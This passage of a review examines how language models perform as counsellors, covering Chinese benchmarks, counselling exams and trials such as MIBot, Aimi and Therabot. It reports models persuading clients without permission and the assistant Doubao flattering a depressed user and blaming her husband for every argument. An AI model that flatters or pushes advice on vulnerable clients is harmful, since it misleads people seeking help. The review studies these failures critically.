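The models persuaded without permission once every five to eight exchanges, compared with once every 37 for the human counsellors. Baichuan2, for example, did so about 21 times per 100 exchanges (3.83 ÷ 18.30), and the human counsellors about 3 times (1.57 ÷ 57.93).

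That multiple of five to eight is probably too high, because the human sessions were spoken and a spoken exchange contains less than a typed one. Per word the counsellor produced, the models persuaded roughly two to four times as often as the humans. Persuading made up 5% to 8% of the models' coded behaviour and just under 4% of the human counsellors', or one and a half to two times as much. The models do worse on all three measures, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which one is used.

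All of these figures also divide one average by another, when the proper method is to work out a rate for each session and then average the rates. The two results can differ a great deal if sessions vary in length, and the standard deviation of the human sessions' length (66 exchanges) was larger than the mean. For example, if one counsellor persuades twice in 10 exchanges and another twice in 190, dividing the totals gives 2 per 100 exchanges, but the average of the two rates is about 10 per 100. If AnnoMI's lecturing counsellors also had the short sessions, the true gap would be narrower. Each model also had only ten sessions, and Baichuan2's averages apparently come from nine, since they are all multiples of a ninth or half a ninth.

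The share of persuasion attempts made with the client's permission can be compared across sessions of different lengths. Human counsellors had permission about a third of the time (0.80 of 2.37 attempts per session), compared with 8% for Baichuan2, 3% for Llama 3 and none for ChatGLM-4. Either the models seldom asked for permission or clients seldom asked for their advice. In MI, clients are supposed to have a choice about whether to hear such persuasion.

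The models also gave neutral information about ten to thirteen times as often per exchange. They did not simply copy this talkativeness from their training data, in which the counsellor's replies averaged 29 words and the client's messages 57. In the test, the models wrote most of the words. A model may give more advice when the client says little. The topics may also have encouraged advice, since two of each model's ten clients wanted help with insomnia, for which most people expect tips.

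### CARE-Bench

In *CARE-Bench*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested larger models over whole conversations in Chinese, though not on MI. They began with more than 1,500 published reports of real counselling cases. GPT-4o sorted the details of each report into fields such as family background, life events, personality and current concerns, and two psychologists corrected the results. The team kept 500 profiles, covering eight topics and a range of ages and personalities.

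Ten psychologists then talked to the clients, played by Qwen2.5-Max, and reported wherever a client behaved unrealistically. Their comments became rules, about five for each client and in one case 22. For example, a client who is closed to new ideas, disagreeable and anxious should at first object stubbornly to suggestions and later show helplessness. Before sending a client's reply, the program checks it against the rules, rephrased as yes-or-no questions, and rewrites it until it passes. Two psychologists had to approve every client.

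The rules made the clients more convincing. Two professionals talked to 50 of them and rated their authenticity, on average, 5.85 out of 7 without the rules and 6.25 with them. But the clients were still fairly easy to counsel, even with this much expert help. Their scores for challenging the counsellor were 3.83 without the rules and 4.08 with them, the lowest of the six qualities rated.

Six models counselled all 500 clients. GPT-4o then scored the conversations on three established scales. The Working Alliance Inventory measures the relationship between counsellor and client, a subscale of the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory measures empathy, and the Counselor Competencies Scale measures counselling skills.

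| Model | Type | Alliance (1 to 5) | Empathy (−3 to +3) | Skills (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | general-purpose | 3.96 | 2.10 | 4.39 |
| GPT-4o | general-purpose | 3.62 | 1.59 | 3.81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | general-purpose | 3.59 | 1.70 | 3.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | general-purpose | 3.51 | 1.63 | 3.72 |
| CPsyCounX | Chinese counselling model | 3.51 | 1.68 | 3.52 |
| MeChat | Chinese counselling model | 3.26 | 1.44 | 3.45 |

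DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly highest on all three scales. Wang, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning it writes before replying, in which it inferred distorted beliefs behind the client's statements. That may be right, but none of the other five models reasons this way, and DeepSeek-R1 differs from them in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that reasoning made the difference.

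GPT-4o seems to have scored the conversations fairly overall. Two psychologists scored 100 of them, and their averages were within 0.04 of GPT-4o's on each scale, whereas the automated raters in Kiuchi and colleagues' Japanese study scored overall quality more than a point too high. But the psychologists' published averages pool all six models, so the ranking of the models relies on GPT-4o's scores alone.

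All the models were weak at what the skills scale calls confrontation, which means pointing out a client's contradictions or evasions so that the client can examine them. Most kept the conversation pleasant instead. Confronting counts against a counsellor on the MITI, where the word has a somewhat different meaning that covers arguing, blaming and warning. A model trained never to disagree would therefore lose marks for confrontation on the skills scale but not on the MITI. An MI counsellor would usually respond to a contradiction by reflecting both sides of it.

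The models did worse with clients who were anxious or low in openness, conscientiousness or agreeableness. Psychologists who read the poor sessions found that the models pushed tasks on unconscientious clients before addressing their sense of futility, which lost the clients' trust, and repeatedly told anxious clients to calm down. Scores were also lower for male clients, children under 12 and behaviour problems, a category that includes addiction. The low scores on behaviour problems matter most here, because MI is meant to help people change their behaviour. However, the low scores may partly reflect the clients, since such clients are hard for people to counsel too and no human counsellor took the test.

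### Chinese counselling models and their data

CARE-Bench suggests that a good general-purpose model beats an older Chinese model built for counselling. The older models' training data may explain part of the gap. *Psyche-R1*, a 2025 paper on a psychological model, lists the main collections as CPsyCounD with 3,134 dialogues, PsyDTCorpus with 5,000 and SMILECHAT with 55,165. SMILECHAT, which was used to train MeChat, consists of single questions and answers that ChatGPT expanded into conversations. CPsyCounD reconstructs conversations from counselling reports, so neither dataset is a record of what a Chinese counsellor said to a client.

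*Beyond Empathy* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found the same order with human judges. Five psychology graduate students rated single replies without knowing which model had written them. On professionalism, CPsyCounX scored 0.48 out of 4, DeepSeek-V3 1.88 and GPT-4o 2.17. Much of the material came from English-language Reddit posts, which was unfair to a Chinese model. PsyLLM, a counselling model the team tuned from the newer Qwen3-8B, scored 2.33, slightly above GPT-4o, so specialised training can still help if the starting model is recent.

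Two 2026 papers do not fully settle the matter. *CounselTraj* (November 2026) compares a new Chinese counselling model with nine public ones over whole sessions, but all nine are specialised, so it does not show whether any of them is better than a general-purpose model such as DeepSeek. *TrustMH-Bench* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which partly tested counselling in Chinese, compared six specialised models with recent general-purpose ones, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The specialised models conversed adequately but were weak on tasks that required knowledge, risk judgement or keeping to professional limits. The general-purpose models were stronger overall, but they agreed too readily with users' biased views and fell short on ethics. Similarly, in Wang, Jin and colleagues' Chinese scenarios, two counselling models breached ethical principles far more often than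 OpenAI's models did.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked from real sessions in *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach*. They obtained anonymised records of 68 counsellors and 4,063 clients of a Chinese counselling service, all of whom had agreed to research use, and used about 105,000 of the counsellors' replies to train two models named YuanChat. Another model, GLM-4, first rewrote each reply to fit its label more closely, so the training text is not quite what the counsellors said. Two experts checked a sample of the rewritten replies and accepted only 59% as suitably empathic.

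In an evaluation similar to a frozen-transcript test, eight clinicians read 70 moments from real sessions, each followed by seven possible replies, six from models and one from the counsellor in the session. They rated each reply from 0 to 2 without knowing who or what had written it. For empathic attunement, YuanChat's better version averaged 1.28, against 0.33 for the same model before training and about 1.13 for the counsellors. The difference between YuanChat's better version and the counsellors was not statistically significant on any of the four qualities rated. CharacterGLM, which its developers built to play characters in conversation, not to counsel, had the highest average on all four.

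The finding that models can match or beat human counsellors on single replies seems to hold in Chinese too. The same objections apply, because most of the counsellors' replies came from recorded speech, which reads badly next to written text, and the clinicians agreed only moderately with one another.

### Passing the counsellors' examination

China used to license counsellors through a national written examination, and language models did poorly on its questions in early tests. *Psychological Counseling Ability of Large Language Models* (Peng and Nie, 2025) used 1,096 multiple-choice questions from the skills part of the Level 3 paper, for which the pass mark is 60 out of 100. GLM-3 got 46.5% right, GPT-4 46.1%, ERNIE-3.5 45.8%, Gemini 45.0% and GPT-3.5 32.9%. These models date from about 2023, and the scores are now out of date.

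ERNIE-3.5's score rose to 59.6%, just below the pass mark, when it could consult the official guidebook. The paper's breakdown by question type suggests a higher score, because the correct answers for the three types add up to 733 of 1,096, or 67%.

Peng and Nie also asked the questions in English, and all five models did worse. GLM-3 fell to 29.9% and GPT-4 to 40.6%. Working in Chinese therefore didn't hurt the models on these questions, not even GPT-4, an American model, although some of the drop in English may come from translating terms that Chinese textbooks use in their own way.

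Later models do much better. *Evaluating Psychological Competency via Chinese Q&A in Large Language Models* (2025) collected 6,005 practice questions for the counsellor and psychotherapist qualifications. Models answered them with the answer options shown, and answered a subset of 3,432 without the options.

| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 60% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 62% |
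| Qwen3-14B | 78% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 65% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84% | 64% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 90% | 76% |

The rise from 46% to 84% doesn't measure progress, because the questions differ from Peng and Nie's. Progress can be measured across three generations of Qwen at the same size, whose scores rose from 60% to 78%. Some of that gain may come from memorization, because the practice papers were freely available online and could have been in the training data. Most models scored 13 to 20 points lower without the answer options, so part of the high score comes from skill at picking an answer out of four or five.

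None of this measures counselling skill. A model can correctly answer an exam question about how a counsellor should respond to a client's conflicted silence, yet still fill every silence with 50 words. The paper warns of this gap between examinations and practice. *CPsyExam* (2024), an earlier collection, tried to narrow it by adding case analysis, but it is still a written test.

Knowing more psychology did not obviously make a model a better listener. In the 2025 examination study, GLM-4-9B scored 67% and Baichuan2-7B scored 43%, the lowest of any model named there. Hu and colleagues built two of their motivational interviewing (MI) counsellors on these models, and the two performed similarly in MI sessions. The Baichuan2 counsellor had slightly lower global scores and persuaded more, but a larger share of its reflections were complex (31% against 24%). Both models had been given the same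 MI training before the sessions, which may have narrowed the gap, and ten sessions each is very few.

The results for reasoning models support the same conclusion. In the examination study, models that reason before they answer did no better than their ordinary counterparts in several comparisons, and at most about a tenth better in the rest. In CARE-Bench, the one reasoning model was far ahead of the others. Reasoning helps a model work out what a client meant, but it is less useful for questions that only require recalling a fact.

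### What real Chinese clients do

All the sessions discussed so far had simulated clients or none. *AI counsellors exaggerate linguistic qualities of human counsellors* analysed real clients' written conversations in Chinese, hundreds with human counsellors and thousands with AI. It found that human and AI counsellors have much in common, including predictable messages and positive sentiment. According to the title, AI counsellors show such qualities more strongly.

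The study also found that clients aligned more with AI counsellors than with human ones, meaning that their language came to resemble the counsellor's more closely. This happened even where the AI behaved in ways that human counsellors did not.

This complicates judging a model by whether its clients voice more change talk as the session goes on. If clients pick up a chatbot's language more readily than a person's, some of that change talk may only repeat the chatbot's words. A smoker who has just read "you want to be there for your daughter" and types "yes, I want to be there for her" has produced change talk but may be no nearer to quitting. Clients repeat human counsellors' words too, so the difference would be one of degree, and it would matter most when comparing chatbots with human counsellors.

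The clients were apparently not randomly assigned to a person or an AI, and people who choose to write to a chatbot may already write differently. This kind of agreement can also be a good sign, since people who get on well often begin to talk alike.

### Which differences could be cultural

Advice is the most obvious candidate for a cultural difference, but the models' habit of giving it is probably not specific to Chinese, since it appears in English too. *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment* (2024) compared GPT and Llama models with human therapy on 13 techniques and found that the models often behaved like low-quality therapists, offering solutions when clients shared feelings. GPT-4o gave Oster and colleagues' English-speaking actors long lists of instructions. These findings count against a cultural explanation for the persuading in Hu and colleagues' sessions, or at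 least do not require one. Such an explanation would be that Chinese clients expect a counsellor to tell them what to do, Chinese counsellors oblige, and models trained on Chinese dialogues learned the habit.

Hu and colleagues' design could not have detected a cultural difference because their human counsellors were English speakers whose words had been translated. Perhaps Chinese counsellors persuade as often as the three models did, and perhaps Chinese clients mind it less. To find out, researchers would have to score Chinese counsellors on the MITI. The records behind YuanChat could be one source, although few of those sessions are likely to have been MI.

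The Chinese data also draw partly on American sources. Hu and colleagues took their account of MI from the standard American textbook and used GPT-4 for the rewriting. The multi-session collection by Pan and colleagues uses cases from Chinese journals, but its skills and prompts rest partly on American therapy textbooks. A model trained on such material learns Western methods applied to Chinese lives. Clinics may want exactly that, but it makes these tests poorly suited to identifying a Chinese style of counselling.

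Family is a more plausible case. In Iftikhar and colleagues' study, a client was distressed at breaking family rules, and a model responded with a remark about self-worth. Sixth Tone reports something similar from Beijing, where a woman with severe depression shared her diary with Doubao, an assistant made by the Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Doubao praised her constantly, and when she described arguments with her husband, it blamed him for every one. Being made in China therefore does not protect a model from this problem. Critics of English-language chatbots also complain that they take the user's side, so flattery explains this behaviour at least as well as culture does. CARE-Bench has a category for family relationships, but the topic that stood out as a weakness was behaviour.

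Chinese professionals don't seem to want more gentleness either. Chen Kehan, a Beijing therapist with 20 years' experience who has called for a ban on AI counselling, told Sixth Tone that therapy sometimes requires confrontation, whereas AI accommodates whatever pattern the client brings. The psychologists who worked on CARE-Bench made much the same criticism. Whatever tact Chinese clients may expect, experts in China and in the English-language studies both object that AI is too accommodating.

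The clearest evidence of a difference between countries is in users' preferences. Petrova (2026), in *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use*, reports a study in which Americans preferred a mental-health chatbot that kept the conversation going and disliked emojis, while Chinese users accepted the chatbot whatever its style. If that holds more widely, Chinese users' ratings would be a weak test of a counselling model, since people who accept any style are less likely to mark down a bad one. Wang, Sun and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer from Chinese to other languages, because counselling norms and the ways people express distress differ.

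## What happens when real people are counselled

Simulated clients cannot show how people respond to a model counsellor, or whether anything changes for them afterwards. Live sessions with real people can show both, but researchers testing models on MI have mostly asked participants about their confidence or their impressions of the conversation, and have rarely followed them for longer than a week. Randomised trials of other kinds of counselling can show more because they compare a model with something else.

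### MIBot and 106 smokers

The fullest test so far of MI by a general-purpose model, with people who have the problem, is MIBot. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, describe how engineers at the University of Toronto and clinicians who counsel smokers built it from GPT-4o, using a single long prompt and no further training. (Its transcripts later supplied the client profiles for Evoke-Sim.)

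The team first gave GPT-4o a short prompt to use its own knowledge of MI. They tested it on a simulated smoker and on researchers playing smokers, then read the transcripts together and revised the prompt. The early versions talked too much, guessed how heavily the person smoked, brought up smoking before building any rapport, and moved to planning too soon. Critics of general-purpose models describe similar faults. Among other things, the final prompt instructs the model to delay planning until the client expresses less sustain talk.

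Three more instances of GPT-4o monitored each conversation. One checked the counsellor's latest reply for anything harmful, including a suggestion to smoke, and had the reply rewritten if necessary. Another checked whether the participant was deliberately steering the conversation off topic. The third detected when either side was trying to end the conversation, and the counsellor then summarised it and asked whether the smoker wanted to continue.

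Ali and colleagues recruited smokers of at least five cigarettes a day through Prolific and paid them £5.50 for the session and £1 for a short survey a week later. They kept 106 of the 159 people, mostly smokers with little confidence that they could quit. The conversations took a median of 19 minutes. Each smoker gave three ratings from 0 to 10 before the conversation, straight after it and a week later.

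| Average rating | Before | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Confidence of succeeding | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

Confidence rose by 1.7 points, and nearly all the gain lasted the week. About 60% of the smokers became more confident, 28% did not change, and the rest became less confident. Ali and colleagues chose confidence as the main measure because earlier research found it predicts quitting better than the other two ratings. For comparison, they cite a study in which human counsellors raised confidence by 2.5 points with five MI sessions over ten weeks.

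Without a control group, it is hard to tell how much of the 1.7 points MIBot caused. The selection of participants would push the average up even if the conversation did nothing, because answers to a question like this vary from day to day, and a group with unusually low answers on one day will tend to give higher ones the next time. Payment may also have encouraged smokers to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge.

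The closest comparison is with an earlier MIBot, which combined scripted questions with generated reflections and raised confidence by 1.3 points among a similar number of smokers with low confidence. The studies took place at different times and their smokers started with different average confidence, so the 0.4-point gap is only a rough estimate of what the free conversation added.

Readiness to quit rose by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.22). The lack of a clear increase matters because MI is meant to help people decide, and a smoker can become more confident about quitting without deciding to quit. The researchers also asked about quit attempts and changes in smoking a week later, but they did not include the answers in their main results.

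### What the 98% measures

The abstract reports that 98% of MIBot's utterances kept to MI, which it describes as higher than the rate for human counsellors. This figure comes from an early version of AutoMISC, the automated rater that Ali later refined. In this version, GPT-4o coded utterances that GPT-4o had also generated. Ali and colleagues ran the same rater on a public collection of good and poor counselling demonstrations.

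| | Poor demonstrations | Good demonstrations | MIBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor behaviour consistent with MI | 48% | 92% | 98% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Change talk, as a share of change and sustain talk | 23% | 53% | 59% |

The human counsellors in the comparison were therefore people in demonstrations, which covered alcohol and other behaviours as well as smoking. The rater also counted every question as consistent with MI, whereas the MISC counts only open ones. Ali and colleagues think this made little difference, because neither MIBot nor the good demonstrators asked many closed questions. Ali and colleagues also checked the rater against four people, two of them MI clinicians, on ten transcripts, and they found substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.68 for the counsellor's remarks).

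The reflection-to-question ratio is less secure. When Ali later scored what appear to be the same 106 conversations with the more detailed rater, the ratio fell from 1.3, which is above the MITI's threshold for "fair", to 0.9, which is below it.

### Two counsellors for drinkers

In an earlier project, *Virtual Agents for Alcohol Use Counseling*, Steenstra, Nouraei and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to run an animated counsellor, Dr Anderson, who speaks aloud while the client types. They thought it unsafe to test the counsellor on people with drinking problems, so eight people with professional experience of motivational interviewing (MI) played the clients, in two conversations of about ten minutes each.

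These experts gave the agent 6.1 out of 7 for how well its replies suited MI. Their main complaints were that it relied too much on complex reflections, treated clients as problem drinkers before they had described a drinking problem, and ended the conversation as soon as a client agreed to a small change, without helping to plan it. The last two may stem from GPT-4's prompt, which described the client as referred by a doctor for alcohol misuse and set the goal of finding one step for the coming week.

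In a small frozen-transcript test, the project also had GPT-4 rewrite the counsellor's lines in 12 good demonstration sessions. Its reflection-to-question ratio almost equalled the human counsellors' (1.86 against 1.87), and more of its reflections were complex (63% against 52%). In 2024, then, a model could match people's individual lines on these measures, but experts who sat through a whole session with it found the ending abrupt.

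*Prompting change*, a summary by the Recovery Research Institute, describes a 2025 study in which Suffoletto and colleagues adapted GPT-4 for MI and tested it on 45 Americans aged 18 to 25 who had at least ten drinks a week. Eight people tried the first version and 37 tried a revised one. Conversations with the revised version lasted 11 minutes on average, and 76% of the relevant client talk was change talk. The researchers found no unsafe replies in the transcripts.

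The study reports high MI fidelity, but the scores come from the clients, who were asked whether the counsellor seemed to understand their point of view and helped them see how drinking fitted with what they wanted in life. The revised version scored 83 on the relational questions and 81 on the technical ones, just above the target of 80. Young drinkers cannot be expected to know whether a counsellor is following the protocol, so these scores are better read as a measure of satisfaction. The study had no comparison group and did not ask participants later whether they were drinking less. Some participants found the replies formulaic.

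### Aimi, a novice coach and a script

*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot, Aimi, with a person and with older software, using the same participants for all three. Aimi runs on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024. Before each reply, it works out which of MI's four tasks the conversation has reached and picks a strategy for that task, then writes the reply. Other steps bring the client back to the subject, or return the conversation from planning to evoking if the client has second thoughts about the goal.

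In February and March 2025, 18 adults in Singapore chatted by text with Aimi, a human coach and a scripted chatbot that offered ready-made answers to click. Each session was about physical activity and lasted about 20 minutes. The coach, a member of the research group, had taken a ten-hour online MI course and a two-day refresher. The researchers asked the participants to play someone inactive, so they were not real clients, and two-thirds of them already met the guidelines for exercise.

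An MI expert scored the transcripts with an older version of the MISC. The table gives medians. The last row comes from the participants and the others from the expert.

| | Aimi | Novice coach | Scripted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Complex reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Open questions | 90% | 61% | 50% |
| Behaviour consistent with MI | 100% | 100% | 100% |
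| Client's change talk | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Overall rating of the coach, out of 7 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Empathy as participants rated it, out of 5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.25 |

Aimi scored statistically significantly higher than the novice coach only on open questions and change talk. The expert gave both the same overall rating, indicating average competence, and neither reached one reflection per question. Shenoi and colleagues call the comparisons exploratory because the study used a single rater, a small sample and a role-play.

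MIBot's score of 98% for behaviour consistent with MI is weak evidence of counselling skill, because the scripted chatbot scored 100%. That chatbot hardly ever produced a complex reflection and could not read free text, but its script contained no lecturing. The change talk is also weak evidence. Participants who pretend to be inactive have no real habit to give up, and those who used the scripted chatbot could only choose from the answers it offered.

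Participants' ratings of alliance, empathy, engagement, language and motivation did not differ significantly between the three coaches, though with 18 people only a large difference would have shown up. In their comments, they found Aimi fluent and attentive but tired of its reflections. One said, "The coach repeated my sentences all the time to agree with me." Another asked for a suggestion and had the request turned back into a question, and a third thought it was the coach's job to say how walking would help.

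Some of this criticism applies to MI itself, which asks counsellors to hold back advice. But MI allows counsellors to give advice when clients ask for it, so answering a request for ideas with another question is not good MI. Participants also criticised the human coach for giving too little guidance, and more strongly for slow replies, which took a median of 38 seconds, compared with about 5 for Aimi.

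### A therapy protocol against ordinary ChatGPT

None of these studies could test whether following a protocol helps people more than an ordinary chat with a similar model. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, using a different protocol, solution-focused therapy. In this therapy, the therapist helps a person define a goal and find a small step towards it. They recruited 185 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment and analysed the 147 who had completed the opening questionnaires on time.

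For three weeks, 44 of these people used ChatMind, an app that conducts solution-focused sessions. Another 60 used the ordinary ChatGPT app, which at the time ran mostly on GPT-4o, and talked about whatever was bothering them. The remaining 43 only filled in questionnaires. The researchers asked both chatbot groups to have nine conversations.

| | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all nine conversations | 17 of 44 | 38 of 60 |
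| Depression symptoms (0 to 27), against questionnaires only | 2.7 points lower | 2.5 points lower |
| Anxiety symptoms (0 to 21), against questionnaires only | 2.0 points lower | 1.4 points lower |
| Well-being (0 to 25), against questionnaires only | 0.6 points higher | 1.0 point higher |

Only the two differences in depression were statistically significant, and both were smaller than 3.3 points, which clinicians commonly treat as the smallest difference that matters to a patient. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on a second depression scale, which also measures how much symptoms interfere with daily life.

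ChatMind did not beat ChatGPT on any measure, and their scores on the main depression scale differed by 0.2 points. The trial was too small to show that the protocol added nothing. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's, and a difference at either end would be about as large as the whole benefit of using a chatbot instead of filling in forms. Kuta and colleagues planned the trial as a pilot, with enough people to detect only a very large effect.

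Missing data add to the uncertainty. The paper's text reports that 28 people in the ChatMind group completed the final survey, but its table of participants lists 15. For the whole trial, the text gives 92 and the table gives 71. When the researchers analysed only people who had followed the instructions, ChatGPT did slightly better on depression, though again not significantly.

The contrast between the two chatbots was also less sharp than it sounds. ChatGPT users were told to talk to it as if it were a therapy chatbot, so GPT-4o may have offered something like counselling on its own. Kuta and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean completing the nine sessions. They did not score the conversations against the solution-focused protocol, so it is unclear how closely ChatMind followed it or how far ChatGPT strayed from it. ChatMind also has the same parent company as VOS, the well-being app used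 to recruit some of the participants, though the result was not favourable to ChatMind.

Some evidence on the other side comes from an older kind of chatbot. *New Doc on the Block* includes a 2022 trial in which 172 smokers talked to a scripted chatbot that used either an MI style or a neutral one, and those who got the MI version reported stronger intentions to quit. This is a cleaner test of MI because both versions used the same kind of software. But an intention reported straight after a chat is a much weaker outcome than three weeks of symptoms, and a language model, unlike a script, may not follow its protocol exactly.

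*GenAI-DBT* (2026), another three-way trial in China, randomly assigned 45 university students to learn mindfulness skills for 30 days from a web page, a chatbot, or a chatbot designed around dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions. Only 13 to 15 students per group finished, so even a sizeable advantage for the therapy-based chatbot would be hard to distinguish from chance.

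### Two weeks with a GPT-4o counsellor in China

The larger Chinese trial tested whether a prompted model helps at all. *Self-help AI psychological counseling system based on large language models* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) first compared GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and the Chinese model Yi-Large as counsellors. GPT-4o had the highest total score, and a more elaborate prompt that had it reason step by step raised its score by about two-thirds.

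They then recruited 202 people from the general population, with an average age of 24, and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three versions of the counsellor. Two versions had a human persona, one female and one male, and the third appeared as a plain robot. The trial lasted two weeks, and the researchers measured symptoms again a week after it ended. In the table, a minus sign means the group improved more than the control group.

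| | Average at the start | Female persona, two weeks | Male persona, two weeks | Plain robot, two weeks | All three, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 5.4 | −2.7 | −3.3 | −2.5 | −0.5 to +0.4 |
| Anxiety | 4.7 | −3.5 | −3.3 | −2.8 | −2.8 to −2.2 |
| Stress | 6.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −2.1 | −0.3 to −0.2 |
| Loneliness | 6.8 | −3.5 | −3.9 | −1.8 | −0.5 to +0.1 |

After two weeks, people whose symptoms were initially mild had improved a lot. A week later, the improvement in anxiety remained, but depression and loneliness had returned almost to their starting levels. The counsellor may have given relief while people were using it without teaching them anything they could continue alone. It is not clear why only the improvement in anxiety lasted, since anxiety and depression scores were still closely correlated (0.74) at the last measurement.

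About a quarter of the participants had dropped out by then (153 of 202 remained). The relapse is still the most useful finding for judging other studies of model counsellors, because a trial that stopped after two weeks would have shown improvement in depression, anxiety and loneliness without revealing that most of it was temporary. MIBot's follow-up came one week after a single conversation, and the three-arm ChatGPT trial had no follow-up after its last session.

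The human personas reduced loneliness about twice as much as the plain robot did, but only the plain robot reduced stress.

### Therabot and the trials that followed

The best-known result comes from Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, so they were more ill than those in the trials above.

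Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than the waiting list did, according to Psych News Alert's *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. That figure compares users' symptoms with their own before the trial, so it includes any recovery that would have happened without the chatbot. The announcement also describes a trial of 106 people, about half the published number, presumably because it counts only those who used the chatbot.

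*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot* compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is a weak comparison because people using a chatbot get attention, daily prompts and a reason to expect improvement, while people on the list know they are getting nothing yet. The trial is therefore evidence that Therabot is better than waiting, but not that it is as good as a therapist or better than ordinary ChatGPT. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in 28 times, 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. A model in ordinary use would not have this supervision. The Dartmouth centre that developed Therabot also ran the trial.

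A result from 2026 is less encouraging. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a full year. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports the same result, apparently from the same trial. This is a serious finding because the follow-up was far longer than in any of the other studies here. However, it concerns the effect of offering people a chatbot, and some mothers may have hardly used it. Many may also have had few symptoms to reduce, since Shroff notes that about one woman in eight has depressive symptoms around the time of birth.

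Reviews have not settled whether AI counselling works. In *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (2026), Yesil summarises a review that found modest reductions in depression, but the trials were too weak to show whether the technology caused them. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) updated their search in August 2026 for *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* and still had only ten studies to pool.

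A trial's results depend heavily on what the comparison group receives. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for a review of this problem. One of the cleaner designs was a double-blind trial that the makers of Woebot ran in October 2023. According to *Safety and User Experience*, 81 people used a version of Woebot with generative elements and 79 used the scripted version. This design separates the effect of generated language from the effect of having a chatbot. However, the trial lasted only two weeks, without follow-up, and it could not test the CBT protocol itself because both versions delivered CBT.

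### Empathy as clients report it

Smokers gave MIBot an average of 42 out of 50 on the CARE measure, ten questions about how well a practitioner listened, understood and helped. In a separate study, patients gave primary care nurses an average of 46. The nurses received a perfect 50 in 48% of their ratings, compared with 11% for MIBot. The partly scripted MIBot had scored 36, so generating the whole conversation helped.

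MIBot did worst on showing interest in the smoker as a whole person and on making a plan together. It may have done poorly on planning partly because it was instructed to delay it. Still, 92% of the 106 smokers enjoyed the session and 66% found it helpful.

It is unclear whether MIBot's 42 reflects a weakness in the model or people's attitudes to chatbots in general. The nurses' patients had met someone in person about their own health, while the smokers were paid to type to software. The smokers also knew it was software, and people may give lower empathy ratings to something they believe cannot feel empathy.

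Ratings by people who did not know the source point the other way. In Steenstra and colleagues' study, 40 members of the public read short excerpts about drinking and rated two possible next replies, one from GPT-4 and one from a human counsellor. They rated GPT-4's replies 5.6 out of 7 for empathy and the human counsellor's 3.9. In the Singapore study, Aimi and the novice coach had the same median rating. The researchers did not tell participants which coach was which, but participants could probably tell from the speed of the replies.

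This pattern is what we would expect if ratings fall once people know that a reply came from an AI, but it is not evidence that they do. The blind raters compared single written replies with transcribed speech, and they were not seeking help themselves. To isolate the effect of knowing, researchers would have to show people identical replies and tell a random half that a person wrote them. None of the live-counselling studies described here did that, and doing it with real clients would mean deceiving people about who was counselling them.

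Knowing that the counsellor is a chatbot may also have advantages. In several of the studies that *New Doc on the Block* reviewed, users described chatbots as free of judgement, and some found it easier to admit to smoking or drinking than they would with a person. Kuta and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who believed they were talking to a computer were more willing to show sadness and less afraid of what the listener thought. A client can therefore rate a chatbot below a nurse for empathy and still tell it more. Participants in other studies missed the human touch, and the same people may also find it easier to confide in a chatbot.

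A chatbot can be rated highly for empathy and still fall short in other parts of a session. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers scored a chatbot's live CBT sessions on the scale used for human therapists. The chatbot was remarkably empathic but did not consistently adapt the techniques to the individual. Participants who used Aimi rated its empathy as highly as a person's but complained that it kept repeating what they said.

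### What nobody has measured yet

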